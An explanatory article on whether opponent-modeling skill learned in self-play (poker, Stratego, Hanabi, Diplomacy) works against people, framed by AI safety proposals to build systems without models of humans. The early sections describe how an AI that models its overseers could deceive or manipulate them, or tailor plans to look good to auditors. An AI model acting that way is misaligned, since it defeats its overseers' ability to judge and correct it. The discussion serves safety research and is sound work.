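# Opponent Modeling Without Human Data: How Far Skill Learned in Self-Play Carries Over to People

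## Why some AI designs leave out models of people

Opponent modeling means predicting what another agent will do, or inferring what it knows or wants. A poker player does this when they read a large bet as a bluff. Computer programs can learn to do it from records of human play, or without human records through self-play, which means playing many games against copies of themselves.

Several researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing harm, have proposed systems that would know a great deal about physics and engineering but very little about people. A restricted AI is a system whose designers deliberately keep it from knowledge of human minds and behavior. A human model is any part of a system that represents how people think, choose or respond. The researchers hope that a machine without a human model would be much worse at deceiving or manipulating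 the people who run it. How much protection the restriction gives depends partly on how well skill from self-play works against people.

### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described one such design on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "genie" for an AI that carries out a series of limited orders from people, unlike a "sovereign," which pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* adds the restriction that the AI may not model minds in more detail than some approved class of models permits. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's behaviorist psychology, which avoided talk of inner mental life. Such a system could still understand material things extremely well, perhaps well enough to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

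Arbital lists four difficulties that the restriction might ease. One is that an AI with a good model of its programmers could deceive or manipulate them. Another is "mindcrime," Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of minds inside a computation, which could happen if a prediction of a person were detailed enough to be a person itself. The other two are recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more and more capable, and the danger of an AI reasoning in detail about hostile superintelligences far away. Evidence from games bears mainly on manipulation, so the other three would remain reasons for the restriction even if self-play taught a machine everything it needed to outwit people.

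Yudkowsky allowed some simple models of minds because it is very hard to keep an AI totally ignorant of them. His *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) asks how anyone could build an AI that was excellent at predicting everything in the world except the contents of one basement. Facts connect to other facts, so an AI trying to predict the rest of the house would probably build something that served as a model of the basement without technically being one. Excluding people would be much harder, since they affect nearly everything an AI might study. Yudkowsky answers that the practical reasons for an exclusion rarely require zero knowledge, so a partial exclusion may be good enough. The approved models would have to be clearly too simple to be sapient. The AI might also be allowed a somewhat richer model of its programmers' intentions, but one still too simple for psychological manipulation.

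Arbital describes two kinds of design that might meet these conditions. In one, the AI detects when a modeling problem is turning into a problem about minds and sends it to the approved class. In the other, the system does not improve itself, and engineers who know its algorithms shape its abilities so that it has little capacity for modeling people. Human monitors could approve each new subject of study by hand, but this fails if the system requests a new human-related subject every second.

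Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in a comment that the idea would ever matter. He said he would be shocked if people accepted so large a loss of ability for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could more or less control until it started thinking about people, because such a failure would point to a deep problem that would cause trouble in other ways. So far he has been right about what people will accept, as companies have built today's general-purpose systems from enormous quantities of human writing. Developers do sometimes filter that writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but difficult at scale because of its cost, its errors and the damage it can do to the data. Removing people would be a much broader job than removing the chemistry of weapons, because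 people are in almost every text.

### Audits and manipulation

Two AI safety researchers, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, made the fuller argument for leaving out models of people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use the term "human model" broadly, including models that engineers add with good intentions, such as a learned predictor of which outcomes people will approve.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers using a very capable AI to design a new city's mass transit system. The engineers run it in isolation on invented city data, then on stranger data, and every time it produces sensible plans with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should now build the real transit system depends on whether the AI models people, because the engineers are judging the plans by how good they look. If the AI has no information about what looks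 good to people, a plan that looks good is fairly strong evidence of a good plan. If it has a model of human approval, it may have fitted its plans to the engineers' judgment, and they should expect to be fooled wherever a plan that merely looks good is easier to compose than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for an exam from past papers. The higher the student's mark, the less reliably it indicates knowledge of the subject.

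Kumar and Garrabrant argue that when an AI system models the people who judge it, their judgment is no longer what they call an independent audit. They admit that leaving out human models does not fully restore that independence. When engineers repeatedly reject plans that look bad and then debug the system, they select for systems whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimizes directly against a model of its judges.

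The other argument that concerns games is that a system that models people is closer to one that manipulates them. A good psychological model makes it easier to find security holes, hide activity and manipulate people, because it can indicate which mistakes people are likely to make and which loopholes they may overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant add that human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space," by which they mean the range of systems that engineers might build by accident while aiming at a particular design. If the intended design contains an accurate model of people, a small error may produce a system that uses the model against them. A design without such a model leaves more room for error.

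Kumar and Garrabrant do not present the case for avoiding human models as decisive. A system that knows nothing of people is hard to use well, and even the description of a task can reveal information about the people who set it. For reducing the chance that an AI develops human models, they suggest that training in a virtual world generated by an algorithm is much safer than training on human text and video. Garrabrant later debated with Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, whether avoiding human models sacrifices too much human oversight.

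Self-play in board games comes close to this approach and has a long record. The agent gets the rules and a win-or-loss signal, but no examples of human behavior. Yet agents trained this way bluff, infer what their opponents are hiding, and take advantage of mistakes, against humans as well as copies of themselves. Either these abilities already amount to a model of people, or a machine can outplay people without one. Deciding which is true requires some terms from game theory.

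### The basic terms

The game of matching pennies illustrates most of the terms. Two players, Ann and Bob, each show heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins a coin if the sides match, and Bob wins a coin if they differ. This is a two-player zero-sum game because whatever one player wins, the other loses. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can face. For example, Bob's policy could be to show heads with a probability of 70%.

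If Bob follows that policy, Ann's best response, meaning the policy that earns her the most against his, is to show heads every time. She then wins seven games in ten and loses three, for an average gain of 0.4 coins a game. The exploitability of a policy is the average amount a best-responding opponent wins from it beyond the value of the game. This game is fair, so its value is zero and the exploitability of Bob's policy is 0.4 coins. If Ann and Bob both show heads exactly half the time, neither gains by changing only their own policy. Game theorists call such a set of policies a Nash equilibrium.

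Exploitability figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on training agents for large zero-sum games, averages the two players' gains from switching to a best response, while *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on learning competitive behavior from scratch, adds them. Under both definitions, a pair of policies scores zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

In a general-sum game the players' interests partly agree, so both can gain by cooperating. Suppose Ann and Bob lose each other in a strange city and would be equally happy to meet at the station or the museum. Meeting at either place is a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs are the same at both, so each of them needs to know where the other is likely to go. A convention is a habit that settles such a choice, and it works only if the other person has it too.

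In a game of imperfect information, some players know things that others do not, such as the cards in their own hand. A chess player can look for the move that leads to the best position. In a card game, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, the value of a decision also depends on what the player would have done with other cards, because that determines what an opponent can infer from the decision.

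In self-play, an agent improves by playing current or past copies of itself and raising the probability of decisions that led to wins. In matching pennies, if one copy drifts toward heads, the other learns to play whichever side beats it, and the first copy then shifts in response. Without correction, this process can cycle, so much of the research on self-play is about reducing these swings. Self-play can also be combined with human data. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the Go program AlphaGo combined self-play with supervised learning from human games, and AlphaGo Zero then learned by self-play from scratch.

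### Four games

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is the two-player form of poker that researchers have studied most. Each player holds two private cards, shares five public cards with the opponent, and may bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. There are only 1,326 possible private hands, but every bet can inform or mislead the opponent about which one the bettor holds.

Stratego is a board wargame in which two players each arrange 40 pieces of different ranks in secret and then try to capture the other's Flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until the piece meets an enemy, and each player has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

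Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players build five colored stacks in ascending order. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they can see their teammates' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a limited hint about a teammate's cards, discards a card, or tries to add one to a stack. The team shares one score.

In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers before the First World War and compete for supply centers on a map. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Between turns they negotiate, and because a lone power rarely gets far, they form alliances, which the rules don't require them to keep.

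Heads-up poker and Stratego are two-player zero-sum games, and Hanabi is fully cooperative. Diplomacy is harder to classify. The number of supply centers is fixed, so one player's center is another's loss, but any two players can gain together at the expense of a third. Diplomacy therefore belongs with the general-sum games when the question is what self-play teaches about people.

### Bluffing learned without people

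The rules of poker are enough to produce bluffing, without any information about people. If an agent bets only when its hand is strong, a copy that plays against it long enough learns to fold to every bet, and the strong hands stop earning anything extra. A bet with a weak hand then wins the pot every time, so training makes such bets more frequent. The copy then does better by calling some of them. With a bet the size of the pot, calling pays once more than one bet in three is a bluff, and bluffing stops paying once the opponent calls more than half the time, so training adjusts each frequency in response to the other.

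The same thing happens on a much larger scale in Stratego. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained an agent named DeepNash by self-play, without human games, and entered it on an online platform against strong human players. In one match, DeepNash chased the opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as though it were the 10, the highest rank. The human player lured the Scout within reach of their Spy, which can capture a 10 by attacking it, then attacked and lost the Spy. In another match, DeepNash advanced its real 10, and the opponent apparently took the move for a bluff and lost an 8. Perolat and colleagues remark that a human observer would naturally call such play "deception" and "bluffing". DeepNash has no explicit opponent model, only a policy that turns the visible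 position and recent moves into probabilities for its next move.

Ataraxos, the Stratego program of Sokota and colleagues, does have a component that can be called an opponent model. This belief model estimates hidden information from what a player has seen. The researchers trained it on Ataraxos's self-play games, where the identity of every hidden piece is on record. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of the enemy pieces, plays out its candidate moves under each arrangement with its own policy moving both sides, and shifts probability toward the moves that turned out best. Against a human, it therefore estimates which pieces a copy of Ataraxos would have in that position and how the copy would continue. Sokota and colleagues knew that people play very differently from their program. To help the belief model handle the unfamiliar positions that people reach, they used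 dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They did not train it on any human games.

This is generic opponent modeling, which means predicting or inferring what another agent will do, knows or wants, with no data from people. By the definition above it is not a human model, since nothing in it represents people in particular, but it can still be right about them. DeepNash's trick with the Scout worked because the opponent reasoned sensibly that an unknown piece boldly chasing an 8 was probably a 10, and a copy of DeepNash might have drawn the same conclusion. A model of strong self-play agents also works for people when both have the same reasons for a move, but self-play provides no information about what people do from habit, fatigue or some shared quirk.

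The consequences differ for Kumar and Garrabrant's two arguments. Learning to disguise Scouts teaches a machine nothing about which transit plans please city engineers, so the case for independent audits is largely unaffected. The argument about distance from manipulation is more vulnerable, because much of manipulation consists of acting so that a reasoning observer draws a false conclusion, and a machine can learn to do that in self-play without human examples.

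### Winning, predicting, exploiting, coordinating

"Understanding an opponent" covers at least four skills, though people often speak of it as one. A program can have any of them while lacking others.

Matches against people measure only whether a program can win, and winning may require no knowledge of the opponent. Ataraxos won a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, without adapting to him, although he was free to study its play and adjust.

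Predicting people means giving accurate probabilities for what they will do, including their blunders. A chess coach may foresee where a pupil will go wrong, and a spectator may guess the next move of a champion he could never beat. Playing well can even make a program worse at predicting people. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the poker program Libratus, in its 2017 victory over champion players, relied on aggressive "overbets" that were not then part of top-level poker. Using its policy to forecast how professionals bet would have given wrong predictions for those hands.

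Exploiting people means departing from equilibrium play to earn more from a particular opponent's mistakes. Ann does this when she notices that Bob favors heads and starts playing only heads herself. She needs a prediction of what Bob will do, or at least some experience playing him. She also takes a risk that equilibrium play avoids, because if Bob notices and switches to tails, she loses every game until she changes back. Kumar and Garrabrant fear a system that can infer "what mistakes we might make". Their concern is with prediction and exploitation, and a record of victories is weak evidence that a system can do either.

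To coordinate with people, an agent must know or quickly learn which conventions they use. In Hanabi, two copies of an agent might develop a private code during training in which a hint about red means "play your oldest card." They could score very well together. A human partner would take the hint as information about red cards, and the better the code worked between the copies, the more it would hurt a team of one copy and one human. A restricted AI that must take instructions from people and work beside them would need to coordinate with them more than it would need to beat them at anything.

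## What game theory guarantees without knowledge of the opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game that favors neither side, a player can guarantee not losing on average without knowing anything about the opponent. John von Neumann proved the theorem behind this in 1928. The theorem is the main reason to expect that a program trained only against itself will not lose to people on average, and that expectation may fail where the theorem's conditions don't hold.

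### The minimax theorem

Kjeldsen (2001) recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that von Neumann began by asking how one player among any number should play to get the best possible result, and that he was willing to treat almost any social event as a game. The question is hard because each player's result depends partly on choices that others control. In 1928 he could solve it only for two players whose gains add up to zero.

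His argument starts by supposing that Ann has to choose her policy first and that Bob, against the rules, finds out what it is. Bob then picks whatever hurts her most, so Ann should choose the policy whose worst result is as good as possible, which game theorists call a maximin policy. She can count on at least that result in the real game too, because a Bob who doesn't know her policy can't hurt her more than a Bob who does. Bob can reason the same way and find the policy that limits Ann's winnings as much as possible even if she knows it.

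If both must commit to a single action, the amount Ann can secure and the amount Bob can hold her to may be far apart. In matching pennies, Ann loses a coin if Bob knows her choice, and Bob loses a coin if Ann knows his. Von Neumann closed the gap by letting players choose probabilities and draw the action at random, like a number from an urn. If Ann shows heads half the time, she averages zero even against a Bob who knows that she does this, and Bob can hold her to zero by doing the same. The minimax theorem states that the two amounts always meet once players can randomize. If u(x, y) is Ann's average winnings when she plays policy x and Bob plays policy y, then

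max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v,

where v is the value of the game.

In these games Ann's part of any Nash equilibrium is also a maximin policy, so it earns her at least v on average. If v is zero, she can't lose in the long run. This holds whether Bob is a beginner, a champion, or someone who has spent a year studying her policy, as long as he can't foresee her random draws. It also holds if the game has several equilibria and Bob plays his part of a different one, because each of Ann's equilibrium policies guarantees her at least v.

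Self-play can find such policies from the rules alone. One method, regret matching, has each player choose actions in proportion to how much more each action would have earned in earlier rounds than the player did. The policies may swing back and forth from round to round, but their average approaches an equilibrium. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of equilibrium grows at worst in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error may take four times as many rounds. In large games, programs stop well short of an exact equilibrium, which weakens the guarantee by the amount of their exploitability.

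Kjeldsen notes that critics have called von Neumann's solution too defensive, since it amounts to doing as well as possible in the worst case. A small betting game can be used to calculate how much a player gives up by playing this defensively.

### A betting game

The pot holds 1 coin. One player, the bettor, has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, each with probability 1/2. The other player, the caller, doesn't know which. The bettor may bet 1 coin or check, which means declining to bet. After a check, the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the caller may fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1 coin, in which case the better hand takes everything.

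The bettor always bets the unbeatable hand. Let B be the probability that the bettor receives a worthless hand and bets it anyway, so that B lies between 0 and 0.5. Let c be the probability that the caller calls a bet. Folding earns the caller nothing, so their earnings come from three situations:

- With probability 0.5 − B the bettor checks a worthless hand, and the caller takes the pot of 1.
- With probability B the bettor bluffs, and a caller who calls wins 2, the pot and the bettor's coin.
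- With probability 0.5 the bettor bets the unbeatable hand, and a caller who calls loses 1.

On average the caller earns (0.5 − B) + c(2B − 0.5). The table gives this amount for four calling policies.

| Caller's policy | Never bluffs (B = 0) | Rarely bluffs (B = 0.05) | Equilibrium (B = 0.25) | Always bluffs (B = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call (c = 0) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Call a quarter of bets (c = 1/4) | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
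| Call half of bets (c = 1/2) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always call (c = 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At c = 1/2 the formula becomes 0.5 − B + B − 0.25, so B cancels and the caller earns 0.25 whatever the bettor does. If the bettor bluffs with half of the worthless hands (B = 0.25), the second bracket is zero and the caller earns 0.25 at every calling rate. So the caller can secure 0.25 and the bettor can hold the caller to the same amount, as the theorem requires. If each player put half a coin into the pot, the caller has a net loss of 0.25, so the game is fair only when the players take turns in the two seats.

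Ferguson and Ferguson solve this game in *The Endgame in Poker* for any pot, any bet and any chance of a good hand. The right calling rate depends only on the sizes of the pot and the bet, as long as the bettor's chance of a good hand is below a threshold (2/3 when the bet equals the pot). The caller can therefore play safely without knowing anything about the bettor's habits.

### The price of safety

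Against a cautious human bettor who bluffs with only one worthless hand in ten (B = 0.05), the equilibrium caller still earns exactly 0.25. The caller collects 0.45 from the hands the bettor checks, but loses 0.20 by calling bets that nearly always come from the unbeatable hand. A player who never calls keeps the whole 0.45. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) criticizes equilibrium play more generally for not using what a player has observed about the opponent.

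Never calling carries the same risk as Ann's showing only heads. The cautious person may notice and start betting every hand, in which case B = 0.5 and the caller earns nothing. Calling a quarter of the time is a compromise that earns 0.35 from the cautious person and at least 0.125 from anyone. In this game, every 0.1 coin of extra earnings against the cautious person lowers the guarantee by 0.125 coins. Whether that exchange is a good one depends on how likely the person is to change, which is a fact about the person and cannot be derived from a theorem. Never calling beats equilibrium play as long as the person bets everything in fewer than four hands out of nine and stays cautious in the rest.

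A player can sometimes exploit an opponent without putting the guarantee at risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved their own conjecture in 2015. As Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, some mistakes, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts, cost an opponent money even against a player who sticks to equilibrium. The player can risk whatever the gifts have brought in without losing the guarantee.

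In the betting game, checking an unbeatable hand is a gift to the opponent. The check wins the pot of 1, while a bet would win 1.5 on average against someone who calls half the time, so the check puts the caller 0.5 ahead of the guarantee. That lead offsets two hands of never calling, since each costs at most 0.25.

Calling half the time gives the caller the same expected winnings whatever the bluffing rate B, so bluffing too rarely is not a gift. A caller who insists on the full guarantee therefore can't profit from a cautious person who bluffs too rarely, even if they know about it, unless that person also makes other kinds of mistakes.

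Large games complicate this because no program has an exact equilibrium to depart from. Jeary and Turrini propose counting a program as safe if it does no worse than the worst case of its own starting policy. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, likewise argue that the traditional standard is too strict when a program's ordinary play is already exploitable. Both proposals allow more exploitation, but neither identifies a particular opponent's weaknesses.

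### Misreading a bet

The caller's problem can also be stated as estimating how likely a bet is to be a bluff. By Bayes' rule, that likelihood is the probability of a bluff divided by the probability of any bet, or B/(B + 0.5). In equilibrium it is 0.25/0.75, so a third of bets are bluffs. For the cautious person it is 0.05/0.55, or one bet in eleven.

A belief model trained on self-play games, as Ataraxos's was, would learn one third, which is exactly the rate at which a call breaks even. Calling and folding would therefore be equally good according to the model, but against the cautious person each call loses about 0.73 coins on average. Even with the rules, the cards and the probability calculation all correct, the model's estimate would be wrong by a factor of more than three, because it also depends on the person's habits.

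A program could discover the habit by counting bets. In 100 hands, an equilibrium bettor bets about 75 times and the cautious person about 55 times, and chance usually shifts such a count by only four or five. A hundred hands are therefore normally enough to tell the two apart without any records of other people. This is much harder in real games. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, by the count that Jeary and Turrini cite, so a program will hardly ever see an opponent in exactly the same situation twice. It has to generalize from a few hands and may mistake luck for habit. Data about people in general would help by supplying a reasonable first guess before the opponent has done anything.

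### Three or more players

Ann, Bob and Carol each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays the other two a coin each. The game is zero-sum and symmetric, and it has at least three equilibria: everyone shows heads, everyone shows tails, and everyone chooses at random with equal probabilities.

Suppose Ann plays her part of the random equilibrium while Bob and Carol always show heads. She shows tails half the time and pays two coins each time she does, so she loses a coin a game on average. No other fixed policy guarantees her a smaller average loss, because Bob and Carol may both show the side she shows less often, which makes her the odd one out at least half the time. This can happen without a secret agreement if they simply grew up with the same habit. If Ann knew the habit, she would copy it and lose nothing.

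*Securing Equal Share* (2024) proves that in some symmetric games with many players, no policy secures an equal share against hostile opponents, even if those opponents must all use the same strategy. The minimax theorem's guarantee of a policy that is safe against every opponent therefore does not extend to games with three or more players.

Equilibrium strategies that players choose separately can also fail to form an equilibrium together, even when nobody is hostile. In the Lemonade Stand game, which Facebook AI used to explain the problem when presenting its six-player poker program Pluribus, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are equally spaced, but the arrangement can be rotated to any angle, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If three players each work out an equilibrium separately and take their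 place in it, two of them may end up side by side.

Equilibrium play can still succeed without a guarantee. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) computed an exact equilibrium for a three-player game of imperfect information and built an agent that used it to defeat a variety of realistic opponents. Their results cover only the opponents they tested, whereas the guarantee in the two-player case is proven for all opponents.

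### Shared interests

Even with only two players, the guarantee holds only if their interests are strictly opposed. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, neither gains anything. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. It is an equilibrium for either driver to swerve while the other goes straight. If each driver plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and crash. Ganzfried (2022) uses this game in *Safe Equilibrium* to show how equilibrium and maximin policies can differ outside two-player zero-sum games. The maximin policy is always to swerve, which never loses more than 1 but never gains anything.

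When the players' interests agree completely, a game can have many equilibria, and the difficulty is getting the players to the same one. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with two strangers who must each choose one of ten identical levers. If they choose the same lever they receive 1 point, and otherwise nothing. There is an equilibrium for every lever. Two copies of an agent that train together soon settle on one lever and score 1 every time, but an agent that trained separately will have settled on the same lever only one time in ten.

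Hu and colleagues then reduce the reward for one lever to 0.9. Strangers who aim for the full point now choose blindly among nine levers and match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they always get 0.9. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never choose it, because a pair that trains together can always do better. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, randomly relabels the partner's equivalent choices during training, so that the pair can't rely on an arbitrary preference. Agents trained this way learn to choose the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues prove that if one agent uses other-play, its partner can do no better than to use it too.

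That proof assumes that the choices carry no meaningful labels, and the pair reaches the best result only if both sides follow the same rule. People choosing among real levers might pick the leftmost one or the red one. Game theorists call such obvious choices focal points. These choices come from the players' shared experience, and a machine without that experience can't deduce them from the payoffs.

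Experience with people is not always enough either. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, on a small signaling game. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and can signal to Bob by switching on a light, which uses no points. A correct guess by Bob earns the pair 10 points and a wrong guess loses them 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal and the pair is sure of 5. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" would each earn the full 10 if both players used the same one, but nothing favors either, and players who each choose a convention at random average zero.

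In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice adopted the cat convention, while GPT-5.2 as Bob described the dog convention as the natural one. Across pairings of different models, average scores were well below the safe 5, though some much smaller models took the cautious option. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, even though it still had no consistent convention to share with its copy. The cautious choice was more common in some newer models and less common in others. Since human writing contains no settled convention for this light, training on it gave the models nothing reliable to coordinate on.

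Language is the extreme case of a convention. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, observe that an agent trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not end up speaking English, so it would do badly with an English speaker even after unlimited training. The same problem can arise without words. In their 2021 work, an agent trained from scratch was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in the seven-player game among agents built on human play.

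### What the proofs settle

The proofs show that a machine that knows only the rules of a balanced two-player zero-sum game can learn not to lose on average to any person. They don't guarantee a large winning margin, which depends on how many damaging mistakes the person makes. The guarantee also covers only the game that the rules describe. Ferguson and Ferguson mention "tells," the nervous gestures by which poker players give their cards away, and a casino where somebody watched the cards through a hole in the ceiling. An opponent with such a source of information is playing a different game, and the guarantee doesn't hold for a player whose strategy was calculated without accounting for it.

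The proofs give almost no help in predicting what an opponent will do. In the betting game, even a perfectly rational bettor could bluff at any rate, because every rate earns the same against a caller who calls half the time. Theory gives the safe bluffing rate, but a real bettor may have no reason to follow it.

The proofs about exploiting an opponent don't require records of human play. A machine can exploit an opponent using what it observes during play, and it can do some of this safely when the opponent makes gifts, which are mistakes that give up expected value.

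Self-play provides no guarantee of coordination. Hu and colleagues point out that if a designer could accurately predict what people would do, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. To work smoothly with people, a restricted AI therefore needs much the same knowledge that its designers are trying to leave out, unless people can agree on conventions with it in advance or teach them to it as they go.

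## Matches between self-play systems and human experts

The minimax theorem guarantees that a safe policy exists for a balanced two-player zero-sum game, but not that a computer can find one in a game as large as poker or Stratego. In matches against experts since 2017, programs that learned without records of human play have beaten leading specialists at two-player poker, Stratego, the online strategy game Generals.io and a two-player version of Diplomacy. One has also beaten professionals at six-player poker, where the theorem's guarantee does not apply. A program therefore does not need a model of people to reach superhuman strength in these games.

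Some of these matches tested the programs much harder than others. An expert who plays many games against a program, and knows that it won't change, can look for a weakness and keep exploiting it as long as that works, while someone who plays the program once, without knowing that it is a program, has no reason to look for one.

### Two-player poker

DeepStack and Libratus, both from 2017, play heads-up no-limit hold'em. DeepStack computes a new response to each bet during the hand. In the early betting rounds it can't calculate to the end of the hand, so it estimates the value of later positions with a neural network trained on huge numbers of solved poker situations. It aims for equilibrium play and does not model its opponents' habits. DeepStack beat professionals in an internet experiment, but Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), point out that those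 professionals did not specialize in the two-player game.

Libratus, a poker program built by Brown and Sandholm, played 120,000 hands against four specialists in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days in January 2017. Each professional was guaranteed $20,000, and the four divided another $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the one who did worst. Libratus won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in all. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Libratus finished ahead of each of the four.

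To build Libratus, Brown and Sandholm first had it play against itself in a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands and similar bets as identical. They used no human games, and they took the list of bet sizes mostly from the bets that earlier poker programs had favored. Libratus followed the resulting "blueprint" in the first two betting rounds and then solved the rest of each hand in much finer detail.

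To solve the rest of a hand, a program must estimate what the opponent may be holding. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had been following the same blueprint, so an opponent who had played differently could exploit the error. Brown and Sandholm's method, used in Libratus, adds an imaginary choice. With every hand they might hold, the opponent can either play on against the new solution or collect what that hand was worth under the blueprint. A solution that holds up against this opponent leaves a real one little or no better off than before, however they have been playing. In one small form of hold'em, the older method raised the program's exploitability from 41 mbb a hand to 397, while the new one cut it to 10. In another small game the older method did better, with 5.5 mbb against 23, but it still relies on an assumption about how the opponent plays.

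The professionals did influence Libratus in one way, through their bet sizes. In the first two rounds, Libratus had prepared responses only to certain bet sizes and usually rounded any other bet to the nearest of them, so an opponent could look for sizes where the rounding made it play worse. Each night, Libratus selected the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals had used most that day, favoring those far from any size it had prepared for, and calculated responses to them. In the morning, it added the responses whose calculations had settled on a stable answer.

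The professionals' bets therefore determined which situations Libratus studied, but its responses still came from solving the game. Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus, "to a first approximation," did not exploit its opponents, and that these repairs work against anybody. They describe a partial exception in which the program calculated its response to some bet sizes without allowing for the opponent's other options. It used these responses, which are riskier and even somewhat exploitative, only if the opponent chose that size most of the time. Anyone trying to build a system without information about people would have to count this daily log of bets as human data, although it contains very little about how people think.

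### Six-player poker

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm designed their next program, Pluribus, to beat good players consistently rather than to play an equilibrium, which does not protect a player from losing at a six-player table. Pluribus learned its blueprint strategy in eight days of self-play on one 64-core server, at a cost of about $144 in cloud computing, without data from people or other programs. It did not adapt to its opponents during the matches.

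When Pluribus searches ahead during a hand, it allows for changes in how the other players play. Each player can continue with the blueprint or with a version of it that leans toward folding, calling or raising. Preparing for all four strategies keeps Pluribus from relying too heavily on opponents who play as it does. This is a very simple form of generic opponent modeling, and Brown and Sandholm created it without records of human play.

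In the first of two experiments, five professionals at a time played against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They came from a pool of 13 players who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Everyone kept the same alias, so the professionals could track each opponent's tendencies, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won 32 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 15. The copies could not collude, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are.

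Both win rates include a statistical correction for luck, but the remaining errors are large. The matches are good evidence that Pluribus was winning, but weak evidence about how much. Ferguson's loss of 25 mbb a hand is not statistically significant by itself.

In the odd-one-out game with Ann, Bob and Carol, two players who shared a habit could unintentionally make the third lose. The professionals did not do this to Pluribus, either by accident or on purpose. One likely reason is that poker players rarely gain much by acting together, whereas a Diplomacy player needs allies to make progress. Pluribus's success is therefore evidence about poker and similar games, rather than about multiplayer games in general.

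### Stratego

DeepNash, the first strong Stratego program, played 50 ranked games on the Gravon website over two weeks in April 2022 and won 42 of them. That put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings, and Perolat and colleagues concluded that it played at the level of human experts.

According to Sokota and colleagues, this evaluation was easier than it looks. Most of the strong players had left Gravon by then, and the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program, or that its policy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a flaw they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Pim Niemeijer.

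DeepNash also had some human help, although it trained on no human games. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who co-authored the DeepNash paper, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the developers used what he found to improve the program. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that a similar process, repeated debugging, selects for flaws that the engineers don't notice. In Stratego the process did no obvious harm, but it produced a program that de Boer had trouble faulting and that other experts could still beat.

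Sokota and colleagues designed a harder test for Ataraxos by telling Niemeijer in advance that it would not adapt to him and spreading the 20 games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. De Boer considered these conditions a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Chance plays a large part in Stratego because good players have to randomize, and Max Roelofs, a three-time world championship runner-up, describes the usual margins at the top as razor thin. At the world championship in August 2025, anyone attending could play Ataraxos, and it won 38 of 40 games.

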